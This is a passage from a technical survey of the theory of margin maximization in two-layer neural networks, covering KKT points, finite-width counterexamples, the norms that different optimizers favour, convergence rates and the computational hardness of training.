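Measuring the kernel itself is another way to separate the explanations. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 23 with 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Test accuracy again began to rise at a time proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, but they note that this timing can't distinguish changing features from fixed ones. They therefore tracked the tangent kernel of a network learning addition modulo 97, after removing changes in its overall size. Periodic patterns that match the structure of the task grew stronger between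 steps 3,000 and 20,000, even though training accuracy was flat for much of that time.

The kernel thus changed shape after the network had fitted its data, which can't happen in a model with fixed features. Pracher and colleagues used the squared loss, which gave their networks finite targets to fit, so the measurements don't show whether the new kernel shape came with a larger margin.

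## Theorems and counterexamples for finite networks

In Chizat and Bach's infinite-width theorem, the neurons in the best directions outgrow the others. In a finite network, this can't happen if no neuron starts near those directions. Training still converges to a KKT point of a margin problem in the weights at any width, but how good that point is depends on the architecture, the data and the initial weights.

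### The margin problem in weight space

To simplify the formulas, we drop the prefactor $1/m$ and treat the offset $c_j$ as an extra entry of $a_j$ that multiplies a constant input. The network is then $f(x)=\sum_j b_j\max(0,\ a_j\cdot x)$. Its margin problem is still to minimize $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ over all the weights $w$, subject to $y_if(x_i)\ge1$ for every $i$. Lyu and Li show that this is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin. If the largest normalized margin is $\gamma$, the smallest $\|w\|^2$ is $1/\gamma$.

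A point that satisfies the constraints is a KKT point if there are multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$, nonzero only for examples with $y_if(x_i)=1$, such that $w=\sum_i\lambda_iy_i\nabla_wf(x_i)$. For a single neuron this means

$$a_j=b_j\sum_{i:\,a_j\cdot x_i>0}\lambda_iy_ix_i,\qquad b_j=\sum_i\lambda_iy_i\max(0,\ a_j\cdot x_i).$$

If $a_j\cdot x_i=0$, the ReLU has a kink there, and the condition allows any slope between 0 and 1.

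A neuron whose weights are all zero satisfies both equations for any data, so the KKT conditions don't determine whether that neuron could be useful. If $\lambda_i$ replaces the example weights $p_i$ in the function $J$ from the infinite-width proof, the equations imply that the direction of every nonzero neuron is a stationary point of $J$ on the sphere, and that $J$ equals $\tfrac12$ there. The convex problem for the variation norm also requires $J$ to be at most $\tfrac12$ everywhere on the sphere. A KKT point can violate this condition in any direction where the network has no neuron.

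Lyu and Li also prove that a limit of training solves a support vector machine problem whose kernel is the tangent kernel at that limit. The network's linear approximation around the limit therefore offers no way to reach a larger margin. But this approximation leaves out any zero neuron, because the neuron's output is a product of two zero weights and so has zero gradient.

### Why the margin keeps rising

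Let $L$ be the total exponential loss and $u_i=y_if(x_i)$. Lyu and Li study the smoothed margin

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/L)}{\|w\|^2}.$$

Here $\log(1/L) = S - \log n$, where $S$ is the function from the infinite-width proof. Therefore $\tilde\gamma$ never exceeds the normalized margin and approaches it as the weights grow.

Along gradient flow, $-dL/dt=\|\dot w\|^2$. Homogeneity of degree 2 gives

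$$w\cdot\dot w=2\sum_ie^{-u_i}u_i\ \ge\ 2L\log(1/L).$$

Once $L$ is below 1, so that the network fits every label, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1L=\frac{\|\dot w\|^2}{L\log(1/L)}\ \ge\ \frac{2\|\dot w\|^2}{w\cdot\dot w}\ \ge\ \frac{2\,w\cdot\dot w}{\|w\|^2}=\frac{d}{dt}\log\|w\|^2.$$

The second inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The relative growth rate of the numerator of $\tilde\gamma$ is therefore at least that of the denominator, so $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases. It stays constant only while $\dot w$ points along $w$, so it increases whenever $w$ changes direction. The final margin is therefore at least as large as the smoothed margin at any moment after the network has fitted its data.

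The smoothed margin is also bounded, so it can't keep rising at a steady rate relative to $\log\|w\|$, and there must be arbitrarily late moments at which the direction hardly changes. At such moments $w$ is almost parallel to the negative gradient $\sum_ie^{-u_i}y_i\nabla_wf(x_i)$, so the KKT condition approximately holds with $\lambda_i$ proportional to $e^{-u_i}$. Lyu and Li use this to prove that every limiting direction is the direction of a KKT point.

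### Convergence to a single direction

That result allows several limiting directions, and the weights could drift between them forever. Lyu and Li give a smooth homogeneous function on which this happens. Its graph resembles a Mexican hat with a spiral groove, and gradient flow circles without settling.

*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) ruled this out for ordinary networks. The proof requires the output to be definable, a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation. Networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers satisfy it, and so do the exponential and logistic losses. If such a network is homogeneous and its total loss falls below the loss of a single example with output zero, the normalized weights $w/\|w\|$ converge.

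Ji and Telgarsky bound the distance that $w/\|w\|$ still has to travel late in training by a fixed function of how much $\tilde\gamma$ can still rise. This function shrinks to zero as the remaining rise does. The whole path on the sphere therefore has finite length, so $w/\|w\|$ converges. They note that it isn't clear whether infinitely wide networks are definable, so the proof doesn't establish the convergence that Chizat and Bach had to assume.

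### A neuron that never starts

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, asked whether these KKT points are at least local optima. In many cases they aren't. The simplest counterexample has two neurons without a nonlinearity, each of which reads one input:

$$f(x)=a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2.$$

The training set has one example, $x=(1,2)$ with label $+1$, and the starting weights are $a_1=b_1=1$ and $a_2=b_2=0$. The gradient for $a_2$ is proportional to $b_2$, and the gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $a_2$, so the second neuron stays at zero. The first neuron's weights keep growing and remain equal. The corresponding KKT point is $a_1=b_1=1$ and $a_2=b_2=0$, with $\|w\|^2=2$.

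We can shift a little of the output to the second neuron by setting $a_1=b_1=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ and $a_2=b_2=\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. The output is still $(1-\varepsilon)+2\cdot\varepsilon/2=1$, but $\|w\|^2$ falls to $2-\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the KKT point isn't a local optimum. At $\varepsilon=1$ only the second neuron is left, with $\|w\|^2=1$ and twice the normalized margin of the KKT point.

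Starting at exactly zero is a special case, but starting close to zero is nearly as bad in practice. With $a_2=b_2=0.01$, the second neuron grows faster than the first and dominates in the limit, but it catches up only when both products $a_jb_j$ reach 10,000. The loss is then $e^{-30{,}000}$, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

### The same failure in a ReLU network

In an ordinary ReLU network, the failure can occur without exceptional weights. Vardi and colleagues take two neurons and the inputs $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, both with label $+1$. Suppose the first neuron has a positive output weight and is active on both inputs, while the second is active on neither, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change. The first neuron then turns towards $(0,1)$ and fits both examples by itself.

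The limit is the direction of the KKT point $a_1=(0,2)$, $b_1=2$, with $\|w\|^2=8$. Two neurons, each pointing at one of the inputs, achieve the same unnormalized margin with $\|w\|^2=16/\sqrt{17}\approx3.88$, the minimum for any width. The normalized margin after training is therefore 0.125, although 0.258 is possible. $J$ equals 0.5 at the remaining active neuron but about 1.03 in the two input directions, which contain no neuron.

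If the initial hidden weights have no preferred direction and the output weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, this start occurs with probability about 0.6%. Worse outcomes are possible but rarer. For inputs $(1,h)$ and $(-1,h)$, the trained network has $\|w\|^2=2/h$, while the optimum stays below 4. At $h=0.01$ the margin is 50 times too small, but the bad start occurs with probability of only about one in 100,000.

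More neurons make the failure unlikely on this dataset. Training avoids it if one neuron with a positive output weight starts active only on the first input and another starts active only on the second. Each turns towards the input it is active on and away from the other, so it stays active on only one. $J$ is larger at these two neurons than at any neuron active on both inputs, so they eventually dominate. A random neuron has a 21% chance of being of the first kind and the same chance of being of the second, so the probability that a network of width $m$ lacks at least one kind is at most $2\times0.79^m$. This bound is 19% for 10 neurons and about 1.7% for 20.

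### Architectures that avoid the problem

Vardi and colleagues also found conditions under which KKT points are optimal. The table covers networks in which no two connections share a weight.

| Network | Condition on the limit of training | What the limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | None | Global optimum |
| Linear, two layers, some connections missing | None | Possibly not even a local optimum |
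| Linear, two layers, some connections missing | Every neuron has nonzero weights | Global optimum |
| ReLU, two layers | Every neuron has nonzero weights | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| ReLU, two layers | No neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example | Local optimum, possibly not global |

The proof for two-layer linear networks replaces each neuron with the vector $q_j=b_ja_j$. In the limit, training makes each neuron's weights in the two layers equal in norm, so $\|w\|^2=2\sum_j\|q_j\|$. Minimizing this sum is a convex problem with linear constraints, so its KKT points are global optima. If no $q_j$ is zero, the KKT conditions for the weights imply those for the vectors $q_j$.

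In a ReLU network, the weights also determine which neurons are active on which examples. If no neuron receives an input of exactly zero, a small change in the weights leaves this pattern unchanged, and on each example the network behaves like a linear one with some connections removed. The limit is therefore a local optimum, but a different activation pattern may allow a better one.

Nonzero weights alone don't guarantee that a ReLU network reaches a maximum-margin solution. Vardi and colleagues place four examples with label $+1$ at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$ and start one neuron pointing at each. By symmetry the neurons never change direction, and $\|w\|^2$ is 8 at the KKT point. Two neurons, pointing along $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, would achieve the same margin with $\|w\|^2$ of about 5.66. Sharing weights, as convolutional networks do, or adding a third layer again allows KKT points that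 aren't even local optima, including in linear networks where every neuron receives a nonzero input.

### Symmetric data and three added points

The structure of the data can also guarantee the largest margin. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. Their data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every training input $x$, the set also contains $-x$ with the opposite label.

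On such data, every network with the largest margin represents a linear classifier, the usual support vector machine. Some other KKT points have curved boundaries and smaller margins. But if the initial weights are small enough, gradient flow reaches the largest margin with probability $1-2^{-(m-1)}$ for $m$ neurons, which is 50% for two neurons and 99.8% for ten.

The probability comes from the first stage of training. While the weights are tiny, all outputs are close to zero and the neurons don't affect one another. Each neuron turns towards the average of the signed inputs $y_ix_i$ or towards its opposite, depending on its initial weights. From then on, the network trains like one with two neurons and reaches the largest margin, unless all $m$ neurons turned the same way, which happens with probability $2\times2^{-m}$.

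Lyu and colleagues then show that adding three points to the data can make the result fail. They start with any linearly separable dataset with max-margin direction $w^*$, and a unit vector $v$ perpendicular to $w^*$. The added points are $Hw^*$, $\epsilon w^*+Kv$ and $\epsilon w^*-Kv$, all with label $+1$, where $H$ and $K$ are large and $\epsilon$ is small. With probability $1-2^{-m}$, gradient flow from small enough weights ends with all the weight on one direction. The resulting classifier has a linear boundary and a normalized margin of at most $\epsilon/2$.

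The two side points are a stretched version of the pair $(\pm1,\tfrac14)$. A single neuron can fit both only by pointing between them, which makes both outputs small, while two neurons, each pointing at one side point, would give outputs proportional to $K$. The large point $Hw^*$ ensures that all neurons with positive output weights turn towards $w^*$ early in training, so none is left to point at just one side point.

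If the true rule is the linear classifier $w^*$, the trained network's smaller margin does not hurt its predictions, because its decision boundary is exactly that of $w^*$. The network with the largest margin has a curved boundary. The counterexample shows that training need not maximize the margin, but it is not evidence that networks trained on data like these generalize poorly.

### How the failures fit with the infinite-width theorem

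Both theorems of Lyu and colleagues hold at any width. The second is consistent with Chizat and Bach's theorem, partly because the two results take limits in a different order. Lyu and colleagues fix the width and the random draw and then make the initial weights as small as necessary, whereas Chizat and Bach fix the distribution of the initial weights and then let the width grow. Smaller initial weights give the neurons longer to line up before the outputs become large enough to matter, and the theorem doesn't specify how small the weights must be as the network gets wider.

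The kink of the leaky ReLU also matters, because neurons with a kinked activation can merge in finite time, and after that extra width no longer supplies the missing directions.

Ji and Telgarsky give a condition under which a finite network comes close to the infinite-width margin. They use squared ReLU neurons with fixed output signs and inputs of length at most 1. The limiting margin is the best that any mixture of the final neuron directions can achieve, so it falls below the infinite-width optimum only if those directions don't allow a better one. The final margin is at most $4\epsilon$ below that optimum if, at some moment after the network fits the data, every point on the sphere is within $\epsilon$ of a neuron direction of each sign, and every neuron direction is within $\epsilon$ of its final direction.

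Lyu and colleagues point out that this requires a width exponential in the input dimension. The optimum can't exceed 1 for such inputs, so the bound is vacuous unless $\epsilon$ is below $\tfrac14$. Covering a circle that finely takes at least 13 neurons of each sign, and with 15 inputs and an offset it takes more than 11 billion.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the example with two ReLU inputs, the network needs only one neuron in each of two broad regions, and two neurons can be enough on symmetric data. No result gives a moderate width that guarantees a nearly maximal margin on general separable data. The three added points show that no width guarantees this for every initial scale.

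### Networks that are not homogeneous

The theorems allow offsets in the hidden layer, but a skip connection (which carries the input past a layer) or an offset on the output breaks homogeneity. In 2022, Vardi described the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood. He cites earlier work on sums of homogeneous networks of different degrees, which suggests that training may discard the network with the lowest degree.

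A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a network adds a linear skip connection $s\cdot x$ to its neurons, and that either part could fit the data alone. To produce an output of $u$ on every example, the neurons alone would need a squared weight norm of $u/\gamma$, and the skip connection alone would need $u^2/\gamma_s^2$, for some margins $\gamma$ and $\gamma_s$. For a large total output, the combined squared norm is smallest when the skip connection contributes a constant $\gamma_s^2/(2\gamma)$ and the neurons contribute the rest. The skip connection's share therefore goes to zero as the outputs grow. But the outputs grow only logarithmically with time, so the skip connection can remain important throughout any real training run.

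Cai and colleagues analysed gradient descent on certain non-homogeneous deep networks in 2025. Extending the theory for Adam and the newer optimizer Muon to non-homogeneous networks is still an open problem, according to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

### Which margin each optimizer favours

The results so far in this section are for gradient descent, which takes the steepest step in the Euclidean norm. Other optimizers amount to taking the steepest step in a different norm, and the margin problem then minimizes that norm of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon* proves this for several optimizers with momentum, which average recent gradients before each step.

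| Optimizer | Norm of the weights in the margin problem |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Euclidean norm |
| Signum, which uses only the signs of the averaged gradient | Largest absolute weight |
| Adam with $\epsilon=0$ | Largest absolute weight |
| Muon | Largest spectral norm of any weight matrix |
| Muon for matrices, Adam for the other weights | Larger of the two norms above, with the spectral norm scaled by the ratio of Adam's to Muon's learning rate |

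The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Muon keeps the singular vectors of each averaged gradient matrix but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, so no direction dominates the step.

These theorems apply to smooth homogeneous networks in continuous time and again guarantee only KKT points. For the optimizers with momentum, they also assume that the weights converge in direction to a classifier with a positive margin. For networks of degree 2, the learning rate must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt t$ but slowly enough that its total over time is infinite. Earlier work on homogeneous networks found that a version of Adam with $\epsilon>0$ eventually favours the Euclidean margin, as in the linear case.

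The norm also changes which classifier maximizes the margin in a wide network. If every weight may be as large as 1, all $m$ neurons can be used at full size, and the output divided by $m$ is an average over neurons whose weights lie in a cube. In the limit of large width, the margin problem is therefore the variation-norm problem with a cube in place of the sphere. Some best solution still needs at most $n$ different neurons, but a neuron that uses a hundred inputs is now penalized no more than one that uses a single input. An optimizer that reached this optimum would be less likely than gradient descent to ignore irrelevant inputs.

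The experiments in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon* match the table. Two-layer networks learned to tell odd from even digits on 2,048 MNIST images until the loss fell to $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin and Muon the largest spectral margin. Signum reached the largest margin relative to the largest absolute weight, followed by Adam. ReLU networks showed the same pattern as squared ReLU networks, although the theory extends to ReLU networks only under a further condition on the gradients, which these runs appeared to violate.

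The norm may not be enough to identify the classifier. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, point out that the spectral margin problem can have several solutions, even for a linear classifier of matrices. They studied an idealized version of Muon on data with some wrong labels, where each example also carries a random pattern that helps only with memorizing it. Either Muon or gradient descent predicted new examples much better, depending on how these patterns were arranged.

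## How fast the margin is reached

In the two-point example, gradient flow classified both points correctly from the first moment, but the ratio of its weights took until about $t=10^{60}$ to come within one percent of the max-margin ratio. Maximizing the margin can therefore take far longer than fitting the data. When the neurons move, width also matters, because the margin can become large only if some neurons find the right directions.

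The time needed to fit the data is better understood than the time needed to maximize the margin. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem on lazy training implies that a wide enough network fits all $n$ labels within about $n/\gamma^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Explicit bounds on the time to maximize the margin, and on the width this requires, exist mainly for simplified forms of training.

### The smoothed margin

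Let $z_i$ be the list of the neurons' outputs on example $i$, each multiplied by $y_i$, and let $a$ be the list of weights on the neurons, so that $y_if(x_i)=z_i\cdot a$. Let $\beta$ be the size of $a$ in the norm that defines the margin, and let $\bar a=a/\beta$. Chizat and Bach divide the objective $S$ by $\beta$, which gives

$$G_\beta(\bar a)=-\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta z_i\cdot\bar a}\Big).$$

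Since $S$ exceeds the smallest $u_i$ by at most $\log n$, this smoothed margin exceeds the normalized margin by at most $(\log n)/\beta$.

The error can stay large for a long time. If $L$ is the average exponential loss, then $\beta G_\beta=\log(1/L)$, so the error is at most $\log n/\log(1/L)$ times the smoothed margin. With 10,000 examples, this bound falls below 10% of the smoothed margin only once the loss is below $10^{-40}$. The actual error is smaller if many examples share the smallest margin, and zero if all of them do.

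### Neurons with fixed directions

Chizat and Bach first fix each neuron's direction $\theta_j$ and train only its length $r_j$. The weight on that direction is $a_j=r_j^2/m$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on $S$ multiplies $r_j$ by $1+2\eta J(\theta_j)$ and therefore multiplies $a_j$ by

$$\big(1+2\eta J(\theta_j)\big)^2.$$

Dividing by the total weight turns the $a_j$ into probabilities, and directions with a larger $J$ gain probability at the expense of the others. Up to terms of order $\eta^2$, this is online mirror ascent, a form of gradient ascent that uses relative entropy as the distance between probability vectors and so updates them by multiplication. It is "online" because the function it maximizes, $G_\beta$, changes at every step as $\beta$ grows.

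Standard results on mirror ascent bound how far the average value along the way can fall short of the best fixed choice. Let $R$ be the largest absolute output of any neuron on any training example, and let $\gamma_1^{(m)}$ be the largest L1 margin that the $m$ fixed directions allow. With equal initial lengths and step sizes $\eta(t)=1/(16R\sqrt{t+1})$, Chizat and Bach obtain

$$\max_{s<t}\ \min_i\ z_i\cdot\bar a(s)\ \ge\ \gamma_1^{(m)}-\frac{R\,(8\log m+\log t+1)+4B\log n}{\sqrt t}.$$

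The gap shrinks at least as fast as $\log(t)/\sqrt t$. This bound applies to the best step so far, which may not be the latest.

The constant $B$ is the sum of $1/(\beta(s)\sqrt{s+1})$ over all steps and accounts for the smoothing error. It is finite because $\beta$ eventually grows faster than any power of $t$, but Chizat and Bach give no explicit value, and their bound on $B$ goes to infinity as $\gamma_1^{(m)}$ goes to zero. Even without the $B$ term, with 1,000 directions and $R=1$, the bound on the gap falls below 0.05 only after about 2 million steps.

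### Training only the output layer

With random, frozen hidden weights, the output weights can have either sign, and the relevant norm is Euclidean. Chizat and Bach define $\beta(t)$ as the larger of 1 and the largest value of $\sqrt m\,\|a\|_2$ so far. Each update of $\bar a=a/\beta$ is then an ordinary gradient step, rescaled back to the ball $\sqrt m\,\|\bar a\|_2\le1$ if it leaves it. This is online projected gradient ascent on the smoothed margin.

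Starting from zero, with step sizes $\eta(t)=\sqrt2\,\beta(t)/(R\sqrt{t+1})$, they prove

$$\max_{s<t}\ \min_i\ z_i\cdot\bar a(s)\ \ge\ \gamma_2^{(m)}-\frac{R}{\sqrt t}\left(2\sqrt2+\frac{\sqrt3\,\log n}{\gamma_2^{(m)}}\right),$$

where $\gamma_2^{(m)}$ is the largest margin for these $m$ random neurons. The steps don't shrink to zero, because $\beta(t)$ grows at least like $\sqrt t$. Chizat and Bach note that much smaller steps, of order $1/\sqrt t$, have a nearly identical guarantee of $\log(t)/\sqrt t$, so the method isn't very sensitive to this choice.

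Suppose $R=1$, $n=100$ and $\gamma_2^{(m)}=0.1$. The expression in brackets is then about 82.6. For a margin within 0.05 of the maximum, $\sqrt t$ must be at least $82.6/0.05\approx1{,}652$, or about 2.7 million steps.

This is an upper bound, and a loose one. Almost all of the 82.6 comes from the smoothing error, for which the proof uses only the $\sqrt t$ growth of $\beta$. Chizat and Bach say that they didn't try to make this estimate tight. An intermediate step of their proof shows that

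$$\beta(t)\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma_2^{(m)}}{R}\sum_{s<t}\frac{\beta(s)}{\sqrt{s+1}},$$

which forces $\beta$ to grow roughly like $e^{2\sqrt2\,\gamma_2^{(m)}\sqrt t/R}$. With this faster growth, the same argument guarantees the same margin after about 13,000 steps. Even that covers the worst dataset with these values of $n$, $R$ and $\gamma_2^{(m)}$, and a typical one may need fewer steps.

Both bounds count gradient steps on the logarithm of the loss. As training proceeds, these steps grow relative to gradient steps on the loss itself, so the bounds are compatible with the $1/\log t$ rate for gradient descent on the loss with a fixed step size.

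### Why fixed directions are not enough

The bound for fixed directions concerns $\gamma_1^{(m)}$, which is close to the variation-norm margin $\gamma_1$ only if some fixed neurons lie near the directions that the best classifier uses. With 100 input features, a random direction is within 30 degrees of a given one with probability about $4\times10^{-32}$, so a network would need more than $10^{31}$ random neurons to expect one that close.

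The number of steps needed grows slowly with width, because the bound depends on $m$ only through its logarithm. Raising the width from 1,000 to $10^{31}$ multiplies the number of steps needed for the main term of the bound by only about 70. The obstacle is that each step would have to update $10^{31}$ neurons.

Neurons that move could avoid this problem by turning towards useful directions. But the mirror-ascent argument no longer works for them, because the smoothed margin is concave in the weights on a fixed list of directions but not in the directions themselves. In 2020 Chizat and Bach left open whether any convergence rate could be proved under reasonable conditions, even for an infinitely wide network in continuous time. The survey *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) still describes the global-convergence results for two-layer networks as non-quantitative,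 since nobody knows how many neurons they require.

### Adding noise

One way to get a rate is to change the algorithm. Chizat and Bach cite earlier results of this kind, including a polynomial-time guarantee that Wei and colleagues proved for a perturbed flow.

Mean-field Langevin training adds random Gaussian noise to every gradient step. The noise spreads neurons out and lets them leave bad regions, so training minimizes the penalized loss plus a term that rewards spread. Takakura and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* that the distance of this objective from its minimum falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of both the noise and the penalty. Using $N$ neurons and a step size of $\eta$ adds an error of order $1/N+\eta$ that doesn't grow with time. The result covers the logistic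 loss.

The constant $\alpha$ can make the guaranteed running time extremely long. If both penalty coefficients are 1 and the slope of the loss is at most 1, the proof gives $\alpha=e^{-2/\lambda^2}$. This is about 0.14 at $\lambda=1$, but only $e^{-200}$ at $\lambda=0.1$.

The setting also differs from margin maximization. Takakura and Suzuki's neurons have bounded outputs, and their output layer adjusts instantly to every change in the hidden layer. As with the penalties on lazy training, approaching a max-margin solution would require a very small $\lambda$, where the guarantee is weakest.

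### How long a finite network follows the infinite one

A rate for the infinite network would be useful in practice only if a network of reasonable width stayed close to the infinite one for long enough. Older estimates of the squared difference between the two networks grow like $e^T/m$ up to time $T$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. Ignoring constants, keeping this estimate below 0.01 takes about 2.2 million neurons for $T=10$ and $5\times10^{23}$ for $T=50$.

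Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, replaced the exponential by a polynomial for some problems. Under their conditions, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of neurons is at most of order

$$\frac{\operatorname{poly}(d,t)}{\min(\sqrt m,\sqrt n)}.$$

They apply this to targets that depend on a single direction of the input and give so little signal at first that training takes time of order $d^{k/2}$, for some $k\ge4$. The finite network can then learn the target with a number of neurons and examples polynomial in $d$.

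The improvement comes from a tighter estimate of how errors grow. A small displacement of a neuron grows at a rate that depends on how the neuron's velocity changes with its position. In these problems, that rate is at most a constant times the neuron's speed. If a neuron barely moves for a long time, its error therefore barely grows during that time, whereas the older estimates allowed errors to grow at the maximum rate throughout.

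Glasgow and colleagues use the square loss, keep every hidden vector at length 1 and fix the output weights. Their targets are combinations of finitely many neurons, and they require the loss to curve upwards near each of these neurons. None of this carries over directly to separable classification, where the weights grow forever instead of converging to a finite target.

### Rates close to the target

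The local result for infinitely wide ReLU networks in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* comes with an explicit exponent. For $d+1$ inputs, with $d$ odd, let $s=(d+3)/2$. If the initial density of neurons has $k\ge s-1$ square-integrable derivatives and the target density has one more, the square loss falls at least as fast as

$$t^{-(k+s)/(s-1)}.$$

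With 16 inputs, the least smoothness allowed is eight derivatives for the initial density and nine for the target, and the exponent is $-17/8$.

In one-dimensional experiments with 800 neurons, training converged even from starting points far from the target, so requiring a nearby start may be stricter than necessary. But the proof also requires both densities to be positive in every direction. A max-margin classifier for the variation norm can consist of at most $n$ neurons, which leaves almost every direction empty. Proving a comparable rate for the margin would therefore need a different argument, even if the proof could be extended from the square loss to the logistic loss.

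### Larger steps

Most margin theorems assume steps small enough for the loss to fall steadily. In practice people often use larger steps, and the loss oscillates at first. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that once the loss falls below a threshold inversely proportional to the step size, it decreases at every later step. Below a somewhat lower threshold, the normalized margin also rises almost steadily.

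Large steps can reduce the loss much faster. If training runs for $T$ steps with a step size proportional to $T$, the final loss is at most of order $1/T^2$. Cai and colleagues prove that, for one dataset of two points, the final loss is at least of order $1/T$ in any run where the loss falls steadily.

The benefit for the margin is smaller than this suggests. The margin used in the proof differs from the true margin by a relative error of order $1/\log(1/L)$, and squaring a small loss only doubles $\log(1/L)$. The theorem also doesn't show that the margin reaches its maximum or that the weights converge in direction.

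The faster rate requires linearly separable data and smooth neurons whose slope stays away from zero. The output weights are also fixed, so the network's output grows roughly in proportion to the hidden weights instead of their square. Some of these conditions may be unnecessary, since larger steps also produced a lower loss on the four XOR points, which no line separates. In a four-layer network trained to tell airplanes from automobiles in 6,000 CIFAR-10 images, a step size of 0.2 gave better test accuracy than 0.005.

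Large steps can also delay alignment with the max-margin direction, as Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) showed in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*. Their introductory example is the loss $e^{-x}y^2$, where the $x$-axis represents the max-margin direction. Each gradient step multiplies $y$ by $1-2\eta e^{-x}$ and adds $\eta e^{-x}y^2$ to $x$. If $\eta e^{-x}$ is above 1, $y$ changes sign and grows, which increases $x$ until the oscillation dies down.

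From $(1,\,0.1)$, which is about 6 degrees from the axis, 60 steps of size 0.1 bring the direction within 0.06 degrees of the axis. Three steps of size 10 instead move the point to about $(15.2,\,-2.7)$. The loss has fallen from 0.004 to 0.000002, but the angle has increased to 10 degrees. Each further step shrinks $y$ by only about five parts in a million, because the surface is almost flat there.

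This function isn't a classification loss, but Tarmoun and colleagues find the same effect in linear classification on symmetric data when the support vectors don't span the space of the data. The classifier's direction still converges to the max-margin direction, but a component perpendicular to it can remain at any finite time.

### When training stops early

Real training runs stop long before these limits, so the max-margin classifier may be a poor guide to the networks people use. For example, few runs continue until the loss reaches $10^{-40}$, the level needed to make the smoothing error small.

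A good margin may come much earlier than the best one. In the two-point example, the normalized margin reached 88% of its maximum by $t=10$ and 94% by $t=100$, and only the last few percent took extremely long. Lyu and Li also showed that the smoothed margin can't fall once the network has fitted its data.

For linear classifiers, Bao's theorem guarantees only modest early alignment. The cosine of the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction soon gets close to the data's margin $\gamma$, or to $\sqrt\gamma$ for favourable data. At $\gamma=0.1$, the guaranteed angle is about 84 degrees, or 72 in the better case. Alignment was much closer in Bao's simulations, so the proof probably misses part of the effect. Bao also proves that in this early stage the cosine can't improve faster than about $\log\log t$ when the steps are small.

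In wide networks, the scale of the initial weights also affects how fast the margin grows. In the earlier example with two neurons of fixed direction, the margin reaches 95% of its maximum at an ordinary loss if both weights start at 0.01, but only at an extremely small loss if they start at 1. The reply is therefore more convincing for small initial weights, although very small weights can make ReLU neurons merge. No theorem shows that a network with moving neurons reaches a fixed fraction of $\gamma_1$ by the time it fits its data.

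### How hard the variation-norm problem is

A fast general guarantee may be impossible, because the variation-norm problem contains a hard search. For given example weights $p_i$, one has to find the neuron direction with the largest $J$. Consider neurons without offsets and a dataset that contains both $x_i$ and $-x_i$ for every $i$, all with label $+1$ and with the same weight $p_i$ on both members of a pair. Since $\max(0,u)+\max(0,-u)=|u|$, the search amounts to

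$$\max_{\|a\|=1}\sum_i p_i\,|a\cdot x_i|=\max_{s_i=\pm1}\Big\|\sum_i s_i\,p_i\,x_i\Big\|.$$

Computing the right-hand side means finding the best choice of $n$ signs. Problems of this form include Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

*Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (2023) classifies how hard it is to train two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay, including the max-margin problem. In the worst case, finding even a sufficiently close approximation is NP-hard, but the problem can be solved efficiently for some special kinds of data.

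The problem is tractable when there are few input dimensions and becomes difficult when there are many. A neuron's behaviour on the training set depends on which examples activate it, and one can list all the possible activation patterns. For each pattern the output is linear in the weights, so the whole problem becomes a convex one of finite size. With 1,000 examples and no offsets, there are at most 2,000 patterns for two input dimensions but about $2\times10^{31}$ for 15.

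Limiting the number of neurons makes training harder. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved that training a two-layer ReLU network with a prescribed number of neurons is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs. The variation-norm problem stays tractable in two dimensions because it doesn't limit the number of neurons. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also concerns an exact count of neurons, but in networks with a second hidden layer.

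Other hardness results are closer to the problem that training has to solve. According to *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015), no randomized algorithm can fit even a single unit under a certain piecewise-linear loss in time polynomial in the number of examples, the dimension and the inverse error, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. *$\ell_1$-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time* (2015) considers algorithms that may return any predictor, not necessarily a network. It shows that for ReLU-like neurons, no such algorithm can run in time polynomial in the bound on the weights if a standard problem about learning intersections of half-spaces is hard.

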